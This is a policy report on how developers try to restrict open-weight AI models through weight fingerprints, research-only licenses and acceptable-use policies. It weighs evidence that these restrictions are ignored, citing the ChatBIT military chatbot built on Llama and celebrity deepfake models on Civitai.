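A more reliable method is to mark the weights. An ordinary watermark is the same in every copy and shows only whose model it is. To trace a leak, the developer needs a fingerprint, a mark that differs for each recipient. The developer could shift a secret set of weights up or down by tiny amounts, in a different pattern for each recipient, and record who received which pattern. If a copy leaked, the developer would compare its weights with the unmarked original to recover the pattern, then look up who received it.

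A mark that identifies who received a copy needs only 10 bits to tell 1,000 recipients apart, or 13 bits for 5,000, and even a small model has billions of weights in which to hide it. Distributing the marked copies is less convenient. Separate copies of LLaMA for 1,000 users would have taken up 235 terabytes, though a developer could save most of that space by marking only one of the files.

The hard part is making the mark survive compression, which rounds each weight and can erase tiny shifts, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights again. A developer can repeat the pattern in many places or make the shifts larger, but larger shifts may harm the model. Two recipients can also compare their copies to find where the weights differ, then average the weights or scramble the differences. Some codes can still identify at least one member of a small colluding group, but they need longer patterns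 and stop working if the group is too large.

Even a perfect fingerprint can show which copy leaked but not who leaked it. The recipient may have been careless with a password, or a colleague may have taken the files from a shared server. A developer who wants to punish someone would have to rule out these explanations and show that nobody could have forged the fingerprint to frame an innocent user.

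Mistral's leaked Miqu files are a rare public example of a marked checkpoint. Mensch described them as "watermarked" and knew that they came from a customer's employee. He did not explain whether Mistral had used the watermark to identify the customer or only to confirm that the model was its own. Mistral did not publicly punish anyone, and Mensch suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the poster might consider attribution.

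Everyone who passes a public gate on Hugging Face downloads the same files, so a leaked copy carries no trace of who leaked it. Fingerprinting each copy would also serve little purpose for models like Llama 3.1, because users may repost the weights with the license attached. Fingerprints make the most sense for a small group under a strict non-sharing agreement, where the developer knows every recipient and can penalize them.

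Tracing who shared a checkpoint does not bring the copies back. A developer can at most ask the people and sites that offer them to stop. Some do. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the open-source Heretic project removed its modified Llama models from the pages it controlled after Meta sent a legal notice. Such requests work on people Meta can find who are willing to comply, but not on anonymous users sharing a torrent.

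## What research-only and non-commercial clauses change

A research-only clause limits what people may do with a model's weights, and it mostly affects companies that want to obey the license. Developers also call such terms "non-commercial", and the rules under both labels vary a good deal between licenses.

### Who and what the clause excludes

Meta's 2023 *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed people to copy, modify and distribute the model "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". It banned commercial use of the model, anything built from it and any data it produced, but did not define "research" or "commercial".

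Later licenses are more specific, but they differ on who may use a model and for what. Mistral AI's research license allows personal, scientific or academic research that has no direct or indirect connection to a business. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers a family of image generators, also allows hobby projects and private entertainment, as long as the user earns nothing from the model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), which cover a model that interprets DNA sequences, allow use by individuals and non-commercial organizations, such as universities, but exclude companies altogether. The table applies these terms to some awkward cases.

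| Case | Mistral's research license | FLUX license | AlphaGenome terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's research lab tries out the model | Forbidden as part of staff members' daily work or to generate revenue | Allowed for testing and non-commercial research, outside production | Forbidden, even for non-commercial work |
| A free app with advertising | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Paid work that uses the model's outputs | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden, except for journalism |

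Under Mistral's license, a university researcher and a company researcher could run the same experiment and publish the same paper, but the company researcher would be in breach. The university researcher might also be in breach if a company had funded the work, because the license rules out indirect commercial connections.

Advertising is a harder case under simpler licenses. Some developers use the standard Creative Commons non-commercial licenses, which rule out uses "primarily intended for or directed toward commercial advantage or private monetary compensation". Creative Commons (2009) asked Americans who create or use online content to rate uses from 1 (definitely non-commercial) to 100 (definitely commercial). Creators gave uses connected with online advertising an average of 84.6, and users gave them 82.6. When a nonprofit's ads earned just enough to cover its hosting costs, the averages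 fell to 59.2 and 71.7. In open polls of Creative Commons supporters, the same case averaged 35.7 and 40.3, below the midpoint. Most people in the main survey accepted the license's definition, but accepting it doesn't settle whether a small app with ads breaks the license.

Even the detailed FLUX license is unclear about paid work. One clause lets users use outputs for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the license expressly prohibits it. Another prohibits commercial use of "any data produced by the FLUX Model", which seems to include every image. The license also prohibits any use of the model that leads to direct or indirect payment. An illustrator may be allowed to sell a picture originally made for fun, but probably can't use the model to make the same picture on commission.

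In *Commercial?*, a Hugging Face thread about an earlier FLUX model, MichaelBarryUK asked about commercial use, and Black Forest Labs referred the user to the license. In a later thread, *Licence v-1.1 removes “commercial outputs” line*, a user asked whether freelancers could still use the images in client work. The *FLUX.2-dev* model card allows commercial use of outputs, so the company seems unlikely to pursue illustrators.

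### Whom the clause binds

The clause has the most force against people who have something to lose. A company that sells a product may have to show customers and investors that it has the right to use the model inside it. Universities are also careful. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* page tells users of its computing cluster that the university doesn't supply the model's weights. Researchers have to request them from Google themselves, and in doing so learn the legal limits. The university recommends legal advice for any project that may have commercial interests. Some users avoid restricted models altogether. In *License*, on Hugging Face, mrfakename asked whether Mistral planned to move a model from an earlier restrictive license to an open source one. Someone replied that this was unlikely and advised people to "stay away from these models".

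Someone who runs a model in private risks much less. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking whether people obey AI licenses "severely lacking". Black Forest Labs warns that it may approach "known deployers" of FLUX.2 at random to check that they filter or review images, as the license requires. But the company can approach only the users it knows about, and the model's page showed 320,657 downloads in a month.

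The research-only clause also restricts people according to who they are or whether they earn money, which is a poor guide to how dangerous their use is. Under Mistral's research license, a startup can't use a model to sort its customers' emails, however harmless that is. A hobbyist who wants to see how many strangers the same model can deceive could call the experiment personal research. The license has no list of forbidden uses that would rule this out, although the law might. Meta and Black Forest Labs address harm more directly by adding such lists to their licenses, which include bans on military use and surveillance.

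A non-commercial clause covers many criminals, since fraud is usually committed for money, but a fraudster who already risks prison is unlikely to worry about breaching a license.

### LLaMA's license and the models that followed

Researchers who publicly built on LLaMA generally followed its terms. On March 13, 2023, less than three weeks after Meta announced the model, a Stanford group presented *Alpaca*, a chatbot based on it (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The group fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, which they generated with an OpenAI model. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

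Alpaca's developers prohibited commercial use of the model for three reasons. LLaMA's license required the prohibition, OpenAI's terms barred people from using its model to develop competitors, and the developers had not designed adequate safety measures. They released the data and the training recipe immediately but asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights.

The chatbot Vicuna followed on March 30. To avoid distributing LLaMA itself, the research group that developed Vicuna, LMSYS, posted only the difference between each Vicuna weight and the matching LLaMA weight. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Vicuna, the file contained 0.03. Someone who already had LLaMA could add the two sets of numbers to get Vicuna, but the file was useless alone. LMSYS said it did this "to comply with the LLaMA model license". Meta's license did allow distribution for non-commercial research,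 but it was personal to each user and barred sublicensing, so LMSYS could not give anyone else the right to use LLaMA's weights. The Stanford group later released Alpaca's weights as a difference too, under a non-commercial Creative Commons license, according to its project notes.

LMSYS released only the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which formally left Meta in control of who could run Vicuna, but anyone could add the difference to a leaked copy of LLaMA. The main obstacle was the inconvenience of combining the files, which took about 30 gigabytes of memory for the smaller Vicuna model and 60 for the larger one. After 12 weeks, on June 22, LMSYS dropped this method and began posting complete weights, although Vicuna still used the original LLaMA as its base.

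Businesses that wanted to stay within the law needed a model without the clause. Willison saw the many projects that had used LLaMA despite its non-commercial license as a sign, at the time, of strong demand for an openly licensed alternative. In April 2023 the AI company Together and several research groups announced RedPajama, a project to reproduce LLaMA for commercial use and make the training process more transparent. They began by rebuilding the training data, about 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), from the description in Meta's paper.

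Two Berkeley researchers then used this data to train OpenLLaMA, which they released under Apache 2.0. OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* page reports an average score of 0.55 for the model with 7 billion weights, against 0.53 for the LLaMA model of the same size. The researchers ran the tests themselves and dropped two tasks on which their model did suspiciously well, so the lead means little, but the two models were close. According to The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023), the software OpenLLaMA used to split text into tokens was unsuitable for code. MosaicML had already released MPT-7B for commercial use on May 5, and reported that the model matched the smallest LLaMA model.

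Meta dropped the research-only clause when it released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that only organizations with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate license, though nobody could use Llama 2 to improve other language models. Two weeks later, LMSYS released a version of Vicuna built on Llama 2.

### AlphaFold 3 and its open alternatives

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules, which helps researchers design drugs. Google DeepMind published a paper on it in May 2024 but offered the model only through a website for non-commercial use. According to a *Nature* article quoted by Human Progress, the company argued that this arrangement balanced research access against commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spinoff, uses AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs. Scientists objected that they could not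 reproduce the results without the code and weights, and DeepMind promised to release the model within six months.

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 on November 11, 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but researchers had to apply for the weights. Applicants give an email address at a non-commercial organization and a public web page confirming that the organization exists on Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*. Approved users may share the weights only within their organization and may not use the predictions to train a similar model. Each applicant's file contains a unique identifier, which could help Google trace a leak.

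Google DeepMind has since relaxed the rule on sharing for some models. Under the AlphaGenome terms, a university may pass the weights to another non-commercial organization if it includes the terms with them.

Companies that couldn't use AlphaFold 3 soon had other options. DeepMind's paper described the method in detail, and several groups built their own versions. Chai Discovery, a startup, released Chai-1 on September 9, 2024. Companies could use it for free through a website, including for drug discovery, although the downloadable weights were at first licensed only for non-commercial use. Chai Discovery tested it on PoseBusters, a benchmark of how small molecules fit into proteins. Chai-1 succeeded in 77% of cases, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3.

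Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 on November 17, six days after AlphaFold 3's weights came out. Its license lets companies download, modify and sell the model. The researchers reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's, though AlphaFold 3 seems to have remained better at some harder problems, such as predicting how antibodies attach to their targets.

These dates give a rough estimate of how long each restriction kept law-abiding companies from using a model of similar quality.

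| Restricted model | Announced | Alternative open to companies | Time without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | February 24, 2023 | MPT-7B, May 5, 2023 | 10 weeks |
| LLaMA, 65 billion weights | February 24, 2023 | Llama 2, July 18, 2023 | Just under 5 months |
| AlphaFold 3, used through a website | May 8, 2024 | Chai-1, September 9, 2024 | 4 months |
| AlphaFold 3, run on the user's own machines | May 8, 2024 | Boltz-1, November 17, 2024 | Just over 6 months |

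Most of the time companies spent waiting for a downloadable model similar to AlphaFold 3 passed before anyone outside its developers could download AlphaFold 3's weights. Once the weights were released, their license left companies without a similar downloadable model for less than a week, though the restriction lasted longer for companies that needed AlphaFold 3's extra accuracy.

Meta and Google DeepMind had published enough for others to copy their methods, and rivals could afford the training. The clause would probably remain effective for longer on a model whose method was secret or whose training was very expensive. The teams behind RedPajama and OpenLLaMA used a great deal of computing power to make something very close to a model that already existed.

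### Research-only terms on face datasets

Researchers attached similar terms to datasets before they were common on models, and had much the same trouble enforcing them. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) describes how dataset creators ask for research-only use but can't enforce it once others have the files. For example, about 69% of the images in MegaFace, a large collection of face photos, had Creative Commons licenses that prohibited commercial use, but the papers citing the dataset show that companies had obtained it.

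In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan traced what happened to three such datasets over time by examining nearly 1,000 papers that cited Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M or DukeMTMC. MS-Celeb-1M contains photos of celebrities and other public figures, and DukeMTMC contains surveillance footage from a university campus. Their creators withdrew both in 2019 after criticism over privacy. According to *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Peng and his coauthors found both still widely available on file-sharing sites and inside other datasets. Months after the withdrawals, researchers were still using withdrawn datasets, which appeared in published papers hundreds of times.

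Derivatives are one way that research-only and non-commercial terms get lost. Someone cleans or relabels an image dataset and posts the result under a new name, and people who download it may never see the original terms. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes that derived datasets lose even the warnings and documentation that came with the originals. Fine-tuned models can lose the base model's terms in the same way.

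The people who kept using these datasets after they were withdrawn were mostly researchers who published under their own names and had reputations to protect. Many ignored the withdrawal or didn't know about it. A research-only clause would have restricted them less than the withdrawal did, because it would have allowed much of their work, including work that makes surveillance more effective.

*Multimodal datasets* reports pornographic and racist material in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and recommends a more restrictive license for it. The paper opposes withdrawing the dataset because researchers would struggle to study its problems. The stricter license is meant to limit use outside research in the meantime, and it plausibly would for companies that check licenses.

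### Terms inherited from a base model

Non-commercial terms can also bind developers who didn't choose them. In *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages*, Asadpour (2026) compared a research paper on three computer voices for Central Kurdish, which has about 8 million speakers, with the files its developers had released. The developers had made the voices by fine-tuning F5-TTS, a speech model trained on Chinese and English, on recordings that included 11 hours of audiobooks.

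The voices have a Creative Commons license that forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. Asadpour traced the commercial ban to the F5-TTS weights and the ban on modified versions to the audiobooks' writers and narrators, who had made it a condition of using their work. The model card gives neither source and describes the voices only as "based on the F5-TTS architecture", so a reader could think the team had borrowed a design and trained its own weights.

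A company that wanted to build a Kurdish screen reader might therefore ask the researchers for permission that they can't give. It would need permission from the owners of the F5-TTS weights, and probably from the audiobook owners, who also allowed only non-commercial use. The ban on modified versions also hinders researchers. Asadpour found a fault in how the software handles long numbers that two lines of code would fix, but concluded that nobody outside the project could publish the correction. Other scientists may retrain the voices to check the results but may not share the retrained models. Asadpour suggests that developers license recordings, weights and code separately, and state where each restriction comes from.

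### What developers gain from the clause

A non-commercial clause lets developers charge businesses for a model while researchers and hobbyists use the weights for free. Mistral AI (2024) gave this reason when it introduced a non-production license for its coding model Codestral. It was pleased that others were building "high-margin products" with its models, but complained that this sometimes did nothing for Mistral's own success. Black Forest Labs sells commercial licenses that exempt buyers from the restriction, and those for one of its image models started at $999 a month, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs opens its AI image model FLUX.1 context [dev]*.

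A non-commercial clause probably works best as a way to sell commercial licenses, because the businesses that obey it are also the ones that would pay, but a price list doesn't show how many do pay. The income also depends on having no good free alternative, and such alternatives to LLaMA and AlphaFold 3 appeared within months. A company like Black Forest Labs can protect its income by releasing better models before its rivals catch up.

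A research-only clause may also make a reluctant developer willing to publish weights. AlphaFold 3 is the best example. DeepMind held back the weights partly to protect commercial interests, then released them on terms that excluded Isomorphic's competitors. Nobody outside the company can know whether it would have released them without those terms, but academics did get a model they could run and test. By choosing a research-only license, the developer gives up the EU's exemption for open-source models.

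Taori and colleagues, who developed Alpaca, used the clause partly to warn that they had not made the model safe for the public. They soon took down their own online demo, in part because its content filters were inadequate. Such a warning can prevent accidents, because a careful company that reads it won't offer the model to thousands of customers, whom false or abusive answers could harm. It does little about deliberate misuse, and they acknowledged that people could get around their safeguards once they had the weights or trained a similar model themselves.

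A non-commercial clause is less convincing as a warning when the developer sells exemptions from it. A company that buys a commercial FLUX license doesn't get a safer model, and someone reading the free license can't tell whether the developer banned commercial use because of a risk or for business reasons. Alpaca's announcement avoided this confusion by giving the reasons for its ban, including the lack of safety work.

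## What acceptable-use policies forbid and whether misusers obey them

An acceptable-use policy restricts what people do with a model rather than who may use it, which avoids one weakness of the research-only clause. But the known cases of misuse suggest that these policies seldom stop people who want to do what they forbid.

### From ethical guidelines to license terms

Researchers first proposed licenses with such lists in 2018. They were worried about people releasing AI without considering the ethics, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* One inspiration was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users.

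Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, set out the legal design. They wanted to give developers who feared misuse an option between holding a model back, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-2, and publishing it with no say over its use. The owner of intellectual property can refuse others permission to use it, so the owner can also set conditions on how they use it. A user who breaks a condition risks a lawsuit for breach of contract or infringement. This reasoning assumes that someone owns rights in a model's weights, which lawyers dispute.

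Contractor and colleagues based their sample clauses on ethical guidelines and on developers' own accounts of where a model works badly. The Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for AI, opposes systems that spread lies or propaganda, so a matching clause forbids users to enable this and requires them to take countermeasures if they discover it. For a weather model trained only on data from the northeastern United States, they wrote a clause against using it to forecast anywhere else. Such a clause protects against mistakes more than malice, and well-meaning users have good reason to follow it.

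A clause also has to be specific. The license for JSON, a widely used data format, says that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues point out that most users can convince themselves that they aren't doing evil. A detailed list of forbidden uses makes this harder, but its author has to foresee each misuse.

These licenses spread with a few popular models. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under a RAIL in 2022, and Stable Diffusion followed that August under an adapted version, according to the Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI*. Meta then wrote its own list of prohibited uses for Llama 2, and Google did the same for Gemma. People who fine-tuned a RAIL model had to keep its restrictions, so the many models derived from each popular one came under the same terms.

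McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) measured this growth on Hugging Face in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. In September 2022, 209 model pages had a RAIL, about 1% of those with any license. By January 2024, 41,700 did, or 24%. In 2025 the group counted a smaller share, 12.1%, but this was roughly 78,000 models, so the number of RAILs still grew, though more slowly than that of other licenses.

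The 2024 paper also includes interviews with four people who had released models or software under such licenses. They wanted to share their work but worried about how others would use it. One said writing a license was "not our expertise", which helps explain why so many developers reuse an existing license.

### What the policies forbid

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers, including 12 that released the weights of their main model. Together, the policies contained 127 distinct restrictions. The table groups some common restrictions by how the law treats the acts they forbid.

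| Type of use | Examples | Who else may act against it |
|---|---|---|
| Already illegal | Child sexual abuse material, fraud, malware, discrimination against protected groups | Police, courts and regulators |
| Harmful but often legal | Misinformation, content that encourages eating disorders, undisclosed machine-written text | Often nobody |
| Regulated professional work | Medical, legal and financial advice | Licensing bodies and professional regulators |

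The sorting varies by country. Some hate speech that is a crime in Germany is legal in the United States, for instance.

More than 40 of the 127 restrictions concern content that may be illegal, and all 30 policies also contain a general ban on breaking the law, so naming a particular crime forbids nothing new. It can warn a careless user, but it does little to deter criminals who already risk prison.

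The policies matter more for harmful acts that are legal, because the developer's rule may be the only one against them. Developers also disagree most about these acts. Nine startups, including Anthropic and OpenAI, prohibited political uses such as campaigning, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Only four developers banned content that promotes eating disorders. Misinformation or disinformation was banned by 26, while 21 specifically mentioned harm to children. Klyman suggests that some developers care more about political and reputational risk than about the severity of the harm. However, the count of 21 understates how many policies protect children, because the general ban on illegal content already covers child sexual abuse material.

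Eight policies restricted medical advice. One type of clause makes an exception for work that medical professionals oversee. Hospitals and doctors are likely to follow such rules, because doctors can lose their licenses and hospitals employ lawyers. The rules can also prevent useful work if the developer writes them too broadly.

Some restrictions have little to do with harm to the public. Of the 30 policies, 22 forbade training other models on the model's output or building a competing service.

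McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 types. Almost all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, most covered privacy, and only some covered medical or military uses. Similar clauses can differ in scope. BLOOM's license forbids users to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which, read literally, rules out a harsh restaurant review. Meta's equivalent for Llama covers only harassment, abuse, threats and bullying.

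### How many leading models have a policy

Most popular open-weight models have no binding list of forbidden uses. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licenses, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT. Another 17.8% had custom licenses with use policies, such as Llama's license and the RAILs. Google's Gemma models, which had a separate policy, made up 3.4%. The remaining 17.4% had other terms or no stated license.

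The count predates Gemma's move to Apache 2.0, so the share with a policy may since have fallen.

Some developers publish a usage policy that users may never see. Alibaba has one on its website for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500. The model cards don't mention the policy, and neither do the licenses, which permit any use.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under a license with a list of forbidden uses, then released R1 a month later under the MIT license, which has no such list, as McDuff and colleagues (2025) note. R1 was built on V3 and was better at reasoning, so the more capable model had fewer restrictions. Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a use-restricted license to an open source one and then back again.

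Developers have a commercial reason to drop use restrictions. Klyman observes that a cautious legal department may advise a company to choose a model without them, even if the company doesn't intend to do anything they forbid. McDuff and colleagues add that nobody has tested these clauses in court, which makes it harder for a company to know what it is agreeing to.

### Military work on Llama

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on one of Meta's Llama models (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*). The report was based on a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army. They had fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue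 to process intelligence and support operational decisions.

Reports differ on which model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta announced the original LLaMA. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* names the original. Meta's terms prohibited military use of both models, so the researchers violated the terms either way.

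The ChatBIT researchers published under their own names, identified the model they used and described plans to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning and command decisions. In another paper, two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming electronic systems from the air. The ban evidently did not deter either group.

Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta's Joelle Pineau doubted that so little training data could have achieved much. The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models but did not say how they had measured this or whether anyone was using the model. The case is good evidence that people ignored the policy, but weak evidence that China gained a military advantage from doing so. William Hannas of Georgetown University didn't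 see how anyone could keep Chinese researchers away from such models.

Three days after the report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin. That the contractors needed an exception suggests they had been obeying the policy. The ban had probably held back American companies with cautious lawyers, while Chinese military researchers used the model openly.

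The exception also shows that a developer can revise its list of banned uses when its interests change. According to Klyman, OpenAI had reportedly removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses that January to make it easier to partner with armed forces.

### Sexual deepfakes from open image models

Sexual deepfakes provide evidence on a much larger scale. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 image models modified to depict real people and tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing such models. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in any ordinary sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

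Most of these variants were made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training one can take as few as 20 photos of a person, 15 minutes and a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one of the models, but a few had shared many, including one who had uploaded 975.

Hawkins and colleagues labeled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX by hand. About 2,080 targeted identifiable people, 96% of them women. None of the descriptions mentioned consent. Uploaders rarely stated a sexual purpose, but many hinted at one. Among the celebrity models on Civitai, 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude". Civitai's rules forbade suggestive depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be vague.

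These figures don't count breaches of the models' licenses. Stable Diffusion's license prohibits harassing or defaming others. Making sexual images of a woman without her consent would very likely violate that term, but making an ordinary portrait of an actor might not. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and download counts don't show what people did with the models. But the figures also leave out variants kept private, and one variant can produce any number of images.

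The hosting website made a bigger difference than the license. Within the same two model families, deepfake models made up 18.5% of the variants examined on Civitai but 3.8% of those on Hugging Face. The comparison is rough because the researchers looked only at LoRA variants on Civitai and the sites attract different users. Still, both sites offered variants of the same models, so the base models' terms can't explain much of the gap. Hosts have since removed many deepfake models.

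*Deepfakes on Demand* covers models rather than the images people made with them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* examines both, using more than 40 million user-generated images and 230,000 models on Civitai. It reports a disproportionate rise in sexual and other explicit content, and many models intended to mimic real people.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, set up its own Spaces, which are small apps on Hugging Face that let people use a model without downloading it, and recorded what people asked for. It published the results in July 2026. It logged 1,081 requests, according to Moon (2026), *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of the requests were sexual, and that 83% of the sexual ones sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person, in some cases a minor.

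The people who found these apps may not be typical of those who download image models. But they sent requests that the app's operator could record, and a person running a model at home has even less reason to hold back. The researchers also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found that none screened users' prompts or images, as the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress pointed out in a letter to Hugging Face's chief executive.

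Someone who lacks the skill to run a model can ask a stranger to do it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes 4chan users requesting, making and trading sexual fakes. Open-source tools have helped them expand their targets from celebrities to ordinary people. In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found that people with more technical skill gravitate to forums like 4chan, where members exchange tools and methods as well as images. To have much effect, a policy would have to deter those few skilled people, who have chosen an anonymous forum for making the images it forbids.

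### Why developers rarely detect a breach

The known cases became known because someone published a paper, put a model on a public site, or sent a request to an app that researchers were monitoring. Most people who misuse a model do not need to do any of these things.

Suppose a student runs Stable Diffusion at home and sends classmates a fake nude image of another student. To enforce the license, the developer would have to learn about the image, show that its model had produced it and work out who had run the model. The student's computer never contacts the developer. The image usually contains nothing that reliably identifies the model, and many other models could have produced something similar. A user who runs the model on their own machine may be able to remove any watermark the developer adds.

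The police have an easier task because they can start with the victim and trace who sent the image without knowing which model produced it. San Francisco likewise relied on laws against such images, rather than a model's license, when it sued the operators of deepfake sites in 2024.

Contractor and colleagues recognized in 2022 that some breaches would be hard to detect, and suggested that developers could require annual audits or regular reports on use. This could work for a developer with a few dozen business customers, but not for a model with millions of anonymous downloads.

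In 2025 McDuff and colleagues called for new tools to track whether people follow use restrictions, and discussed several methods that might help. Developers can count how many models have a given license, because Hugging Face publishes that information, but they have few ways to see what people do with the models.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning public code | Projects that use a restricted model | The purpose of the project, and all private code |
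| Public complaints | Misuse that someone notices and reports | Most private use |
| Fingerprints in the weights | Online services that run a copy of the model | Use on a private computer |
| Watermarks in the output | Images or text that came from the model | Who made them, and anything with the mark removed |

A developer could detect online services that run its model by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. A service that gave the same answer would probably be running the model, but the developer would still have to find out whether the service was doing anything the acceptable-use policy forbids.

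These methods would mostly help with public activity, where ordinary searching already works fairly well. Hawkins and colleagues found tens of thousands of deepfake models from tags and names alone, and an attentive reader of Chinese journals could have found ChatBIT. Private use is much harder to find, and McDuff and colleagues think that developers may instead change the model itself so that it performs badly on forbidden tasks. However, people who have the weights may be able to train the ability back in.

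The lack of detection also means nobody knows how common breaches are. The known cases are a minimum, and they come disproportionately from people who didn't try to hide what they were doing.

### Whether the policies are token ethics

Critics argue that use policies are token ethics, letting a developer appear responsible without taking on much responsibility. Klyman gives some reasons to take this criticism seriously. Use policies shift blame from the company that built a model to its users, and Meta's Llama licenses go further by making users cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over how they use the model. Developers also seldom disclose how they enforce their policies.

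In Klyman's sample, developers that released weights prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for those that kept them private. This may be because a long list adds little burden for a developer that can't enforce it. But the numbers varied widely within both groups, from 6 to 44 among the open developers, so the gap in averages is weak evidence of a general difference. Many open developers also copy the long standard list from a RAIL, and the comparison excluded those with no policy.

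Defenders reply that a policy can be worth having even if determined misusers ignore it. It tells people what the developer considers unacceptable, and Klyman expects most users to comply because they have no interest in producing forbidden content. According to Contractor and colleagues, many companies review the license of any software they use and avoid breaching it for fear of an expensive lawsuit. Chae and colleagues argue that a policy can shape a community's expectations even where nobody can realistically sue.

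A written policy also gives people grounds to object to misuse. An engineer whose manager wants to build a forbidden product can point to the license, and a host can cite it when removing a model. Meta could immediately call the Chinese military's work unauthorized because its policy prohibited military use. It could not have done so if it had released the model under Apache 2.0, which permits such use.

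The list of forbidden uses can also affect the model itself. Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid several kinds of harmful output that its use policy also covers, including help with crime and unqualified medical advice. The model may therefore refuse some forbidden requests even from users who never read the policy, though people with the weights can remove this safeguard.

Acceptable-use policies also burden conscientious users most, because misusers can ignore them. A researcher testing whether a model will help with fraud may have to ask it for exactly what the policy forbids. Klyman cites a review of seven major developers with use policies, which found that none of them gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

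The evidence that misusers ignore the policies is much better than the evidence that other people follow them. The evidence of violations includes named military researchers and thousands of deepfake models. The evidence of compliance is mainly what lawyers and researchers expect companies to do, plus indirect signs such as Meta's exception for defense contractors. Mitchell (2023) sensibly argues in *Open RAIL M Unclear* that legal terms can be worthwhile even if they don't always work, but that working sometimes doesn't make them wise in every case.

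Comparing how often people misuse similar models with and without a policy would provide better evidence. Chae and colleagues recommend such studies but warn that cause and effect would be hard to establish. For example, DeepSeek released V3 with a list of forbidden uses and, a month later, R1 without one. R1 was also more capable and far more famous, so if people misused it more, the missing list might not be the reason.

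## How restrictions disappear as models are copied and modified

People can follow an acceptable-use policy only if they know about it. Many users get a model from someone other than its developer, often in a modified form, and see the policy only if everyone along the way passed it on. License drift is the loss or change of these terms as people copy a model, modify it and build it into software.

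### Gemma's flow-down clause

Developers try to prevent drift with a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who redistributes a model or a modified version to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* contains a detailed one. It still covers Gemma models older than Gemma 4. Anyone who distributes an older model or a derivative must:

- include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that governs the copy, and tell recipients about them
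- give every recipient a copy of Google's terms
- mark any modified files as modified
- add a text file stating that Gemma's terms apply.

Google counts offering Gemma over the internet as distribution, so a company that hosts the model must also pass on the restrictions. The company is exempt only from adding the notice file that other distributors must include.

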